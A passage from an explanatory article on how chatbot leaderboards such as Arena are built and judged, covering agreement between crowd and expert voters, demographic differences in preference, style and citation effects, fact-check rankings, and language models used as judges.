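These percentages make the agreement look closer than it was, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd chose it 81.2% of the time and expert 1 chose it 89.4% of the time. If every verdict named a winner, chance agreement would be

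0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75%

which is slightly more than the 72.8% observed. Calculated this way, kappa for the crowd and an expert runs from −0.07 to 0.42 across the four comparisons. For the two experts it is 0.51 on one pairing and 0.16 on the other. Ties would lower chance agreement and raise these values, so they are only a rough guide.

The evidence for ranking-level agreement is better but covers very few models. All the judges put GPT-4-Turbo ahead of both opponents.

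| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against | Crowd | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The crowd's margins were smaller than the experts', which is consistent with the crowd making more random errors. But the judges disagreed about which opponent was stronger. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than Llama-2-13B according to the crowd and expert 1, but slightly worse according to expert 2, by a difference small enough to be due to chance.

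All these battles involved one dominant model, so they show little about close contests, which decide most ranks on a leaderboard. The experts were students at Berkeley, where the site's developers also worked, and there is no evidence that they were experts in every subject users asked about. The voters had the advantage of having written the prompts and knowing what they wanted.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

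MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, made a larger test possible. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) judged each comparison. The 227 annotators could declare a tie, and did so about a quarter of the time.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the verdicts of experts and crowdworkers. The two experts on each comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "expert verdict" often depended on a rule for resolving splits. The main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even on these, the experts and the crowdworkers gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time (about 265 comparisons).

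The rankings of the six models were nevertheless identical. Jha found the same pattern on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. On 246 comparisons where neither group was split, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, but their judgments ranked the six models in the same order.

Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because comparisons where both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. But the figure for the full dataset depends on how split verdicts are handled.

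| Rule for two annotators who disagree | Different verdicts | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |

Recording splits as ties gives the lowest rate of opposite winners because a group with a tied verdict has no winner to contradict. Jha attributes the changed ranking in the last row to an imbalance in the data, where answer B wins 1.78 times as often as answer A. The rate of opposite winners varies twelvefold across these rules, even though none of them contains information about the models.

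The groups disagreed on 48% to 51% of comparisons, about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. If errors caused most of the disagreement, it should have been rarer when one model was clearly better. However, these rates are about twice the 23.6% on unanimous comparisons, so they must include many split verdicts, and the rule for resolving split verdicts could hide a link between disagreement and the gap in quality.

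### Would a longer leaderboard change?

Experts and crowdworkers ranked the models identically, but Jha warns that the choice of judges may still matter. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6. The two closest models in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart, so by this estimate they had a 38% chance of swapping places.

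To estimate what would happen with more models, Jha spread them evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points. If q is the chance that two neighbours swap, and K is the number of models, this formula reproduces the published results:

chance that the order changes = 1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1)

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that the order changes |
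|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that each model's shift is independent of the others and follows a bell curve. It also assumes that the shifts on a longer leaderboard would be as large as those of the six models in MultiPref. Jha thinks the estimates are, if anything, too low, because models on real leaderboards cluster more tightly than evenly spaced ones.

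As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the MultiPref comparisons and found that the two groups' rankings differed in 28% of resamples, the same as the formula's result for six models. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the formula's 28% applies to evenly spaced models, while the real gaps ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points. One pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that the real rankings differ must be at least 38%, and the formula gives about 60% when all the real gaps are used. Resampling also reuses the same annotators' verdicts, so it does not test how different annotators would have judged.

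The main conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. If the typical shift were a third smaller, the chance of a changed order would still be about 0.61 for ten models and over 0.99 for twenty. But the new order can still be very similar to the old one. Under Jha's assumptions, about two of the 45 pairs on a ten-model leaderboard would swap, which leaves Kendall's tau at about 0.9. That difference would matter to a company advertising third place, but not to someone choosing between the top and the bottom of the table.

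Uses that depend on single verdicts don't benefit from averaging. For example, a developer who trains a model on crowdworkers' choices will sometimes teach it the opposite of what experts would have chosen. Agreement between a judging model and humans also depends on which humans the evaluator hired. All three judging models that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts.

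### Mistakes or differences in taste

In many battles, people disagree because they want different things. Calculations that treat disagreement as random error assume instead that each battle has a right verdict, which a careless judge may miss.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a similar dataset with three to five annotators per pair of answers. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found conflicting preferences on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

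Three of the researchers then read 50 cases of disagreement from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per case.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements over which response was better involved individual taste or unclear requests. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is wrong. However, the researchers were guessing at other people's reasons, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of nearly 0.6.

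Experts do not share a single standard either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's scores for business proposals with those of nine experts from research and industry. Before any adjustment, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another only 2%. An evaluator who hired just one of these experts would have reached a very different view of the model as a judge depending on which one they chose.

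If disagreement comes from taste, there is no correct answer that all voters share, and the ranking depends on who votes.

### Country and language

Arena's founders expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Later studies recruited people with known backgrounds to find out how much the makeup of the voters could matter.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models in late 2023. To bring out disagreement, the researchers asked participants to hold some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four answers to each opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers converted the ratings into battles.

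Rankings differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Chance probably explains part of these shifts, because they are the largest of many, each region had only a fraction of the participants, and rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied widely.

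The subject of the conversation mattered too. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Arena votes, GPT models ranked significantly higher and Zephyr 7B significantly lower than in PRISM. This difference cannot be attributed to the voters alone, because the two groups also asked about different things and the models in PRISM were told to answer in no more than 50 words.

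Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 men from the US sample chose, the result suited the US population less well than when 100 people from the whole sample did. A choice by 100 white participants gave the population slightly better ratings on average but gave non-white participants worse ones, a loss the overall average doesn't show. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time. But participants usually chose among four models, so a model could be the top choice less than half the time and still win most of its battles against each of the others.

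*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar differences in Arena's own data, using about 89,000 votes with a winner across 52 models and 116 languages. It ranked the models separately for each language family. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 fell to last place among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

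Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The paper reports that 72% of the votes cancel out, meaning that each has an opposing vote on the same pair of models. But if A beats B by 64 votes to 36, then 72 of the 100 votes cancel, and that could happen even if every voter had the same tastes and was judging closely matched answers. The paper also argues that the top 50 models are nearly indistinguishable because only 50 points separate them. But a 50-point Elo lead means winning 57% of battles, which a few hundred votes can establish.

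Moondra and colleagues' rankings by language fit the votes far better than their overall ranking does. However, they tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so few votes, a ranking can closely fit results that are due to chance. Random groups of votes produced less distinct rankings than language groups did, which supports a real effect of language if the random groups were equally small. The data do not identify voters, so even a real effect could mean that models write some languages better than others, rather than that speakers of those languages have different tastes.

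### Age, ethnicity and politics

The largest study with known voters comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the company's ranking, HUMAINE, for which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to the same two models. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities.

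The researchers recruited people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and estimated how far each group's preferences differed from the average. They then weighted each group by its share in the census to get a ranking for the whole population. In the invented example with programmers, the same method would weight the two groups' win rates, 60% and 30%, by each group's share of the company's customers, correcting the site's misleading 54% to 36%. The method works only for characteristics that the evaluator has recorded, and Arena's public votes include the language of the prompt but not the voter's age or occupation.

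| Characteristic | Average difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among the older groups in both countries. Older participants declared ties 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

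The groups were of similar size, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why rankings vary about twice as much with age as with ethnicity or politics. The shifts in rank may still overstate how much preferences differ, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

How often participants called a tie also depended on the question. They did so in 10% of cases when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary conversations seldom test those qualities, so an overall preference is poor evidence about them.

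HUMAINE covers only two countries and does not balance its sample by education or occupation. Its participants were paid, and people who take paid online studies may differ from others of the same age and background. The dataset has kept growing, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a version with 174,000 votes on 33 models.

### Individual taste

People of the same age and country also differ in their preferences. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much, using 128,317 English-language battles from Arena's 2024 and 2025 data. Their statistical model predicts votes from an answer's accuracy, length, formatting and tone, and from the AI model that wrote it, with each user allowed to weigh these factors differently. They then simulated users with different tastes and asked which of ten AI models would suit each user best.

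Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average simulated user, but 53% of users had a different best model. Giving each user their own best model helped only a little, as its answers won 55% of battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro's, a lead of about 35 Elo points. Users' tastes mattered more in combination with the prompt. Picking the best of ten finished answers for each user and prompt won 65% of battles, compared with 54% when the choice was based on the prompt alone.

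These results depend on assumptions about how tastes are distributed, because Arena's data contain only one vote per prompt. The models are also out of date, and Fradkin and colleagues emphasize the method more than the exact gains. Still, the estimates suggest that an average ranking can be a reasonable guide for choosing one general-purpose model, even if most users would rank another model first.

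## Style, length and correctness in human votes

A vote on Arena records which answer the voter preferred when voting. The same voter might have chosen differently after checking the facts, and either choice could favor an incorrect answer.

Voters may prefer a wrong answer to a correct one because it looks more thorough. Suppose someone in La Paz, 3,600 metres above sea level, asks whether an egg needs more or less boiling time there than on the coast. One model writes 300 words under four headings. It explains how egg white sets, how to stop the shell from cracking and how to peel the egg, and it states firmly that the thin air shortens the cooking time. The other model writes, "More, because water boils at only about 88°C there." A voter who doesn't know that the long answer is wrong may well choose it, but would probably choose the short one after looking up the boiling point.

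A correct answer can still lose the vote of someone who has checked the facts. For example, a model asked for a cooking time could reply that cooking times vary with altitude, which is true but unhelpful. Informed voters can also disagree with each other, because one wants advice on peeling and another doesn't. Immediate preference, informed preference and correctness are therefore different, and a plain vote measures immediate preference. Arena voters can check an answer before voting but don't have to.

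### Errors that confident writing hides

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how much errors matter to paid annotators. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

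To test annotators' attention, the study included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown. Annotators correctly gave these texts the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

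Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
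|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of texts | 12.5% of texts |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 60 texts per tone, too few to establish that the cautious texts had fewer errors. The crowd's figures may understate what individuals noticed, because a text generally counted as wrong only if most of its annotators marked it. These problems don't easily explain why the gap between the crowd and the researchers was 22 percentage points for assertive texts and only 5 for cautious ones.

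Assertive texts also got slightly higher overall scores than texts written without an instruction. Cautious texts scored lowest, partly because the models refused about a quarter of those requests. The models are long out of date, and the annotators were judging answers to other people's requests, unlike voters on Arena. Still, the missed errors suggest that telling annotators to check may not be enough to get informed preferences.

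### How style control works

Arena cannot recheck millions of votes by hand, but it can estimate how much length and formatting affect them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method for this called style control, which adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

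For each feature in each battle, the method first calculates a relative difference:

(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

If A writes 520 tokens and B writes 500, the result is 0.02. If A writes 40 and B writes 20, it is 0.33, because the same 20 tokens make a much bigger difference between short answers. The method then rescales each feature so that the effects are comparable, and adds all four to the usual formula:

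log-odds of A beating B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the rescaled difference between the two answers on one style feature, and its coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The fit estimates the models' scores and the four coefficients together. It can separate scores from style effects because a model's answers vary in style from battle to battle. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the coefficient for length goes up. When two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero, so θ_A − θ_B alone predicts the result. A model's style-controlled score is its θ from this fit.

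LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If length differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 Elo points. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A with a lead of 27.

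The next table shows how some models' ranks changed in August 2024. Models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
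| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, lost the most in this table, while Claude 3 Opus gained six places. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. On those prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients are much smaller than the length coefficient. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so when length is left out of the fit, some of its effect is attributed to formatting, and the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. A model that uses less formatting than its rivals then gets a larger correction. The ranking therefore depends on which features the evaluator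 controls for.

Style control began as an optional view. It was evidently the default for ordinary chat by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended Arena's method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted the answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, but that figure also reflects the strength of the models that write cheerfully. In the fit, which controls for model strength, no tone coefficient was larger than 0.043, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect. Very negative answers beat neutral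 ones in 54% of battles, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

With these controls, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Arena said in a statement that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### When style is part of the quality

Style control may take credit away from a model for formatting and length that improve its answers. Numbered steps make assembly instructions easier to follow, and a worked explanation can make a maths answer both longer and more reliable. In July 2026, Arena wrote that rewarding style isn't wrong, because communicating well is an essential part of chat.

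A regression cannot separate the effects of style and content when the two go together. Suppose again that A's long answers beat B's short ones in 60% of battles. A may be padding its answers in a way that impresses voters, or it may be including a necessary step that B leaves out. The recorded votes and lengths could be the same in both cases, so the fit would produce the same coefficient and take the same number of points from A. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised trials to address it. In such a trial, an evaluator could lengthen half of the answers without adding information and see whether they win more often.

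The effect of length on votes also varies with the type of request, so a single coefficient is too crude. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web. They found a coefficient for length of 0.334 overall, but 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact. A correction based on the overall figure would penalise long answers to factual questions too heavily.

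A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its rival's. Someone who plans to use a chatbot without specifying length or format will get answers in the model's usual style, so they may learn more from the uncontrolled ranking. The controlled ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to specify both, provided that the model writes equally well under those instructions.

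### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations can make an answer look reliable even to a reader who never opens them. Miroyan and colleagues studied their effect on 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected between March and May 2025. They added the number of citations to a Bradley–Terry fit, much as style control adds length, and found that answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209).

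A further analysis tested whether the soundness of citations affected human votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into separate claims and compared every claim with the web page cited for it.

| What the cited page did | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supported the claim | 0.29 |
| Had no bearing on the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicted the claim | not significant |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting citations did. The simplest explanation is that most voters did not open the links. This does not show that voters preferred false answers, because a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true. The citations may also not have caused the wins. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, so voters may have been choosing the fuller answers.

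Votes also varied with the kind of source cited. Citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow was associated with winning (coefficient 0.073), and citing Wikipedia with losing (−0.071). These preferences may partly reflect good judgment. In one battle over a sports news question, the losing model cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

In another experiment, voters seemed to respond to the content of an answer. Miroyan and colleagues entered an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary chat site, with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and the rest were ties. But when users wanted to look up a fact, they preferred the version with search, by a margin that chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time. Citations cannot explain that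 preference, because voters did not see them. Voters may have recognised better information, or they may just have liked precise dates and figures. The researchers tested several kinds of request, so one such result is less surprising than it would be from a single test.

### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with fact checks. Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, such as the president's age but not whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability wins the fact check, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win.

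Suppose the long answer about the egg makes eight checkable claims, and only the advice to shorten the cooking time is false. If the checkers are certain about every claim, the long answer averages 0.88, and the short answer wins with an average of 1. But 0.88 is ordinary, since 87% of the claims in Arena's text battles were true. In the average, a false claim that ruins the whole answer counts the same as a wrong detail about peeling.

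An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. On its own, this rule would let evasive models do well, so Arena looks for a single set of scores that fits both the fact checks and the votes. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, the fit minimises

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact checks)

where w, the weight on factuality, is 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a help page, this is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high, while a weight of 100% would favour models that hardly claim anything. The page also concedes that the checks are "very pedantic".

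Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Its text answers contained five claims on average. If each claim had an independent 13% chance of being false, half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Some loss is expected, because models at the top of one measure rarely do equally well on another. The changes also followed a pattern by company, as OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

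Across all models, scores from votes and scores from fact checks had only a weak positive correlation, so a high place in the vote-based ranking is poor evidence of accuracy. Newer models from nearly every company have won more votes, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. In July 2026, Google's most factual models were still those in the Gemini 2.5 series.

The weak correlation does not prove that voters ignore errors. Even a well-informed voter may prefer a much more helpful answer despite a wrong detail, and the fact checks do not measure helpfulness. Unlike style control, they do not penalise a model for a long, well-organised answer if its claims are true. But the results depend on how well AI agents can judge claims from what they find on the web. Arena launched the adjustment as an optional view.

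### Prompts that only experts would write

Another way to get closer to informed preferences is to count only votes from people who probably know the subject. In November 2025, Arena opened a separate ranking, Arena Expert, based on the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and require the deepest reasoning. Arena classifies a vote as expert based on the prompt and does not test the voter.

Arena's December 2025 analysis, *Studying the Frontier*, compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, applying style control to both. Two models that scored almost the same on general prompts scored very differently on expert ones.

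| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |

Claude Opus 4.5 trails Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts and leads it by 105 on expert prompts, which implies that it would win 49% and 65% of their battles. More careful voting would widen an existing gap, not reverse it, so the expert votes must reflect different qualities, unless luck played a large part. Luck probably played some part, because the expert scores rest on about a twentieth of the votes, which makes their error margins roughly four times as wide. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the largest gain of all 139 models, and the most extreme result in a long list tends to be partly luck.

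Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models scored a median of 9 points lower. There were large exceptions, including Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without extended thinking and 52 with it.

The two rankings differ in both tasks and voters, so either or both could have caused the changes. For example, hard tasks may reveal differences in ability that any attentive voter would notice. MultiPref avoids this problem because its experts and crowdworkers judged the same answers.

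Expert prompts and fact checks do not always favour the same models. Anthropic's models gained an average of 22 points on expert prompts, the most of any company's, but fell or stayed level when Arena added fact checks seven months later. The two analyses covered different sets of models, which may explain part of the difference. Experts may also care more about sound reasoning on a hard problem than about whether every detail is correct.

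## Language models as judges

Human judgments take a lot of time. In *PARIKSHA*, a study of chat models in Indian languages, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three annotators judge each of 21,690 battles. At about five minutes per judgment, that comes to roughly 5,400 hours of work. Jha had three open models each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons in both orders, which took between 49 and 122 minutes per model on one workstation. Developers who want to rank a new version of a system the same day therefore often let a language model decide the battles.

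The resulting ranking reflects the judging model's choices. How well those choices match people's depends on the subject, how evenly matched the competitors are, and even the judge's required answer format.

### How a model decides a battle

The evaluator starts with a fixed list of prompts and stores each system's answers. For each battle, a program copies the prompt and two answers, labelled A and B, into a template. The template contains criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, and instructions for the judge to give a verdict in a set form, usually A, B or a tie. Many templates also include an instruction to give reasons before the verdict. The program records the verdicts, and the evaluator fits a Bradley–Terry model to them to produce ratings, as with human votes.

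Every system answers the same prompts, whereas on Arena one system can get an easier set than another. But a judging model has to infer from the prompt what the user wanted from the answer, which an Arena voter already knows.

Many judges tend to pick the answer in a certain position, so evaluators often run each battle twice and swap the order of the answers the second time. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts this way. It picks A's answer in both orders on 40 prompts and B's on 25, and on the other 35 it picks whichever answer comes first.

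| Order of the answers | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 75 | 25 | 0 | 191 |
| B always first | 40 | 60 | 0 | −70 |
| Both orders, conflicting verdicts count as ties | 40 | 25 | 35 | 53 |

If every battle is run in only one order, the winner depends on which model the schedule puts first. Running each battle once in random order would give A the same average lead as running it in both orders, because each model would come first in about half of the 35 undecided cases. Random order requires half as many judgments, but the result varies more from run to run.

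### One baseline or every opponent

In all-against-all play, N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For Tamil, Watts and colleagues compared 14 models on 20 prompts, for a total of 91 pairs and 1,820 battles, plus 182 repeats with the answers swapped. Comparing 13 of the models only with the fourteenth, as a fixed baseline, would have taken 260 battles. Adding a fifteenth model would take 280 more battles in all-against-all play and 20 with a fixed baseline.

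A fixed baseline also gives a simple score, the win rate against the baseline, which doesn't change when other models are added to the ranking. But the ranked models are never compared directly with each other, and their order can change with the choice of baseline, as Xu and colleagues found on AlpacaEval.

A fixed baseline also becomes less useful as newer models overtake it. Suppose two new models beat an old baseline on 490 and 485 of 500 prompts. On the Bradley–Terry curve, the first model is 72 points ahead, so it should win 60% of direct battles. But that lead is based on a difference of five verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. In 500 direct battles, the first model would win about 301, which would be very unlikely if the two models were equal.

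### The first benchmarks judged by models

Zheng and colleagues made the method widely known in 2023 with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Its agreement with people rose from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were far apart. When the order of the two answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 did so 24% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggested counting a win only when both orders give the same winner.

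AlpacaEval compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. Long answers did so well that developers could raise a model's score by telling it to write more. Dubois and colleagues tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by asking the baseline model to be brief or detailed, and its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%. They then added a regression, similar to Arena's style control, that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. This narrowed the range to 42% to 52% and raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

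Arena-Hard, also from 2024, used 500 difficult prompts that Arena's visitors had written. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues reported a 98.6% correlation with human rankings and a cost of about $20 per model.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.98 sounds as if the judge could replace the voters. But it summarises the whole list, and most pairs in a long list are easy. The Spearman correlation between two rankings of n models is

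1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

With 20 models, the denominator is 7,980, so even many small errors reduce the result very little.

| Errors in a ranking of 20 models | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| First and second place swapped | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Every model swapped with a neighbour (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) | 0.985 | 0.89 |
| Top five in reverse order | 0.970 | 0.89 |

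A judge that reversed all ten of these neighbouring pairs would still reach 0.985. A judge that reversed the order of the top five would reach 0.97, although someone choosing among those five would do better by ignoring the judge.

Adding weak models to the list usually raises the correlation, because almost any judge can tell a leading model from a small old one. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 on AlpacaEval is good evidence that length control helped, since both figures come from the same kind of comparison, but it doesn't show that the judge could separate models of similar strength. Testing that would require computing the agreement only among such models and collecting enough human votes to know their true order.

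### Battles in ten Indian languages

Watts and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on subjects where its knowledge was probably weaker than the annotators'. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each of ten languages. Half were about health and finance, and half depended on local culture, such as a question about why film actors become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Between 12 and 20 models answered the prompts in each language. The annotators, many from rural and marginalised communities, saw two answers on a smartphone without the models' names, chose one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. The majority verdict was used, and a three-way split was counted as a tie.

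Annotators and GPT-4 also scored single answers for fluency, quality and invented facts. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for both tasks.

| Prompts | Battles: between people | Battles: people and GPT-4 | Scores: between people | Scores: people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

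In pairwise battles about health and finance, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The gap was wider on cultural prompts, and much wider when GPT-4 scored answers one at a time. When scoring, it gave higher marks than people did and missed many invented facts, whereas in a battle it only had to pick the better answer.

The rankings from battles had an average Kendall's tau of 0.76, ranging from 0.66 in Bengali to 0.85 in Gujarati. With 14 models, a tau of 0.76 means about 11 of the 91 pairs were in a different order. Marathi was among the languages where GPT-4 agreed least with people on single battles, yet its tau was 0.82. Many of GPT-4's errors in Marathi must have cancelled out or fallen on pairs of models far enough apart to keep their order.

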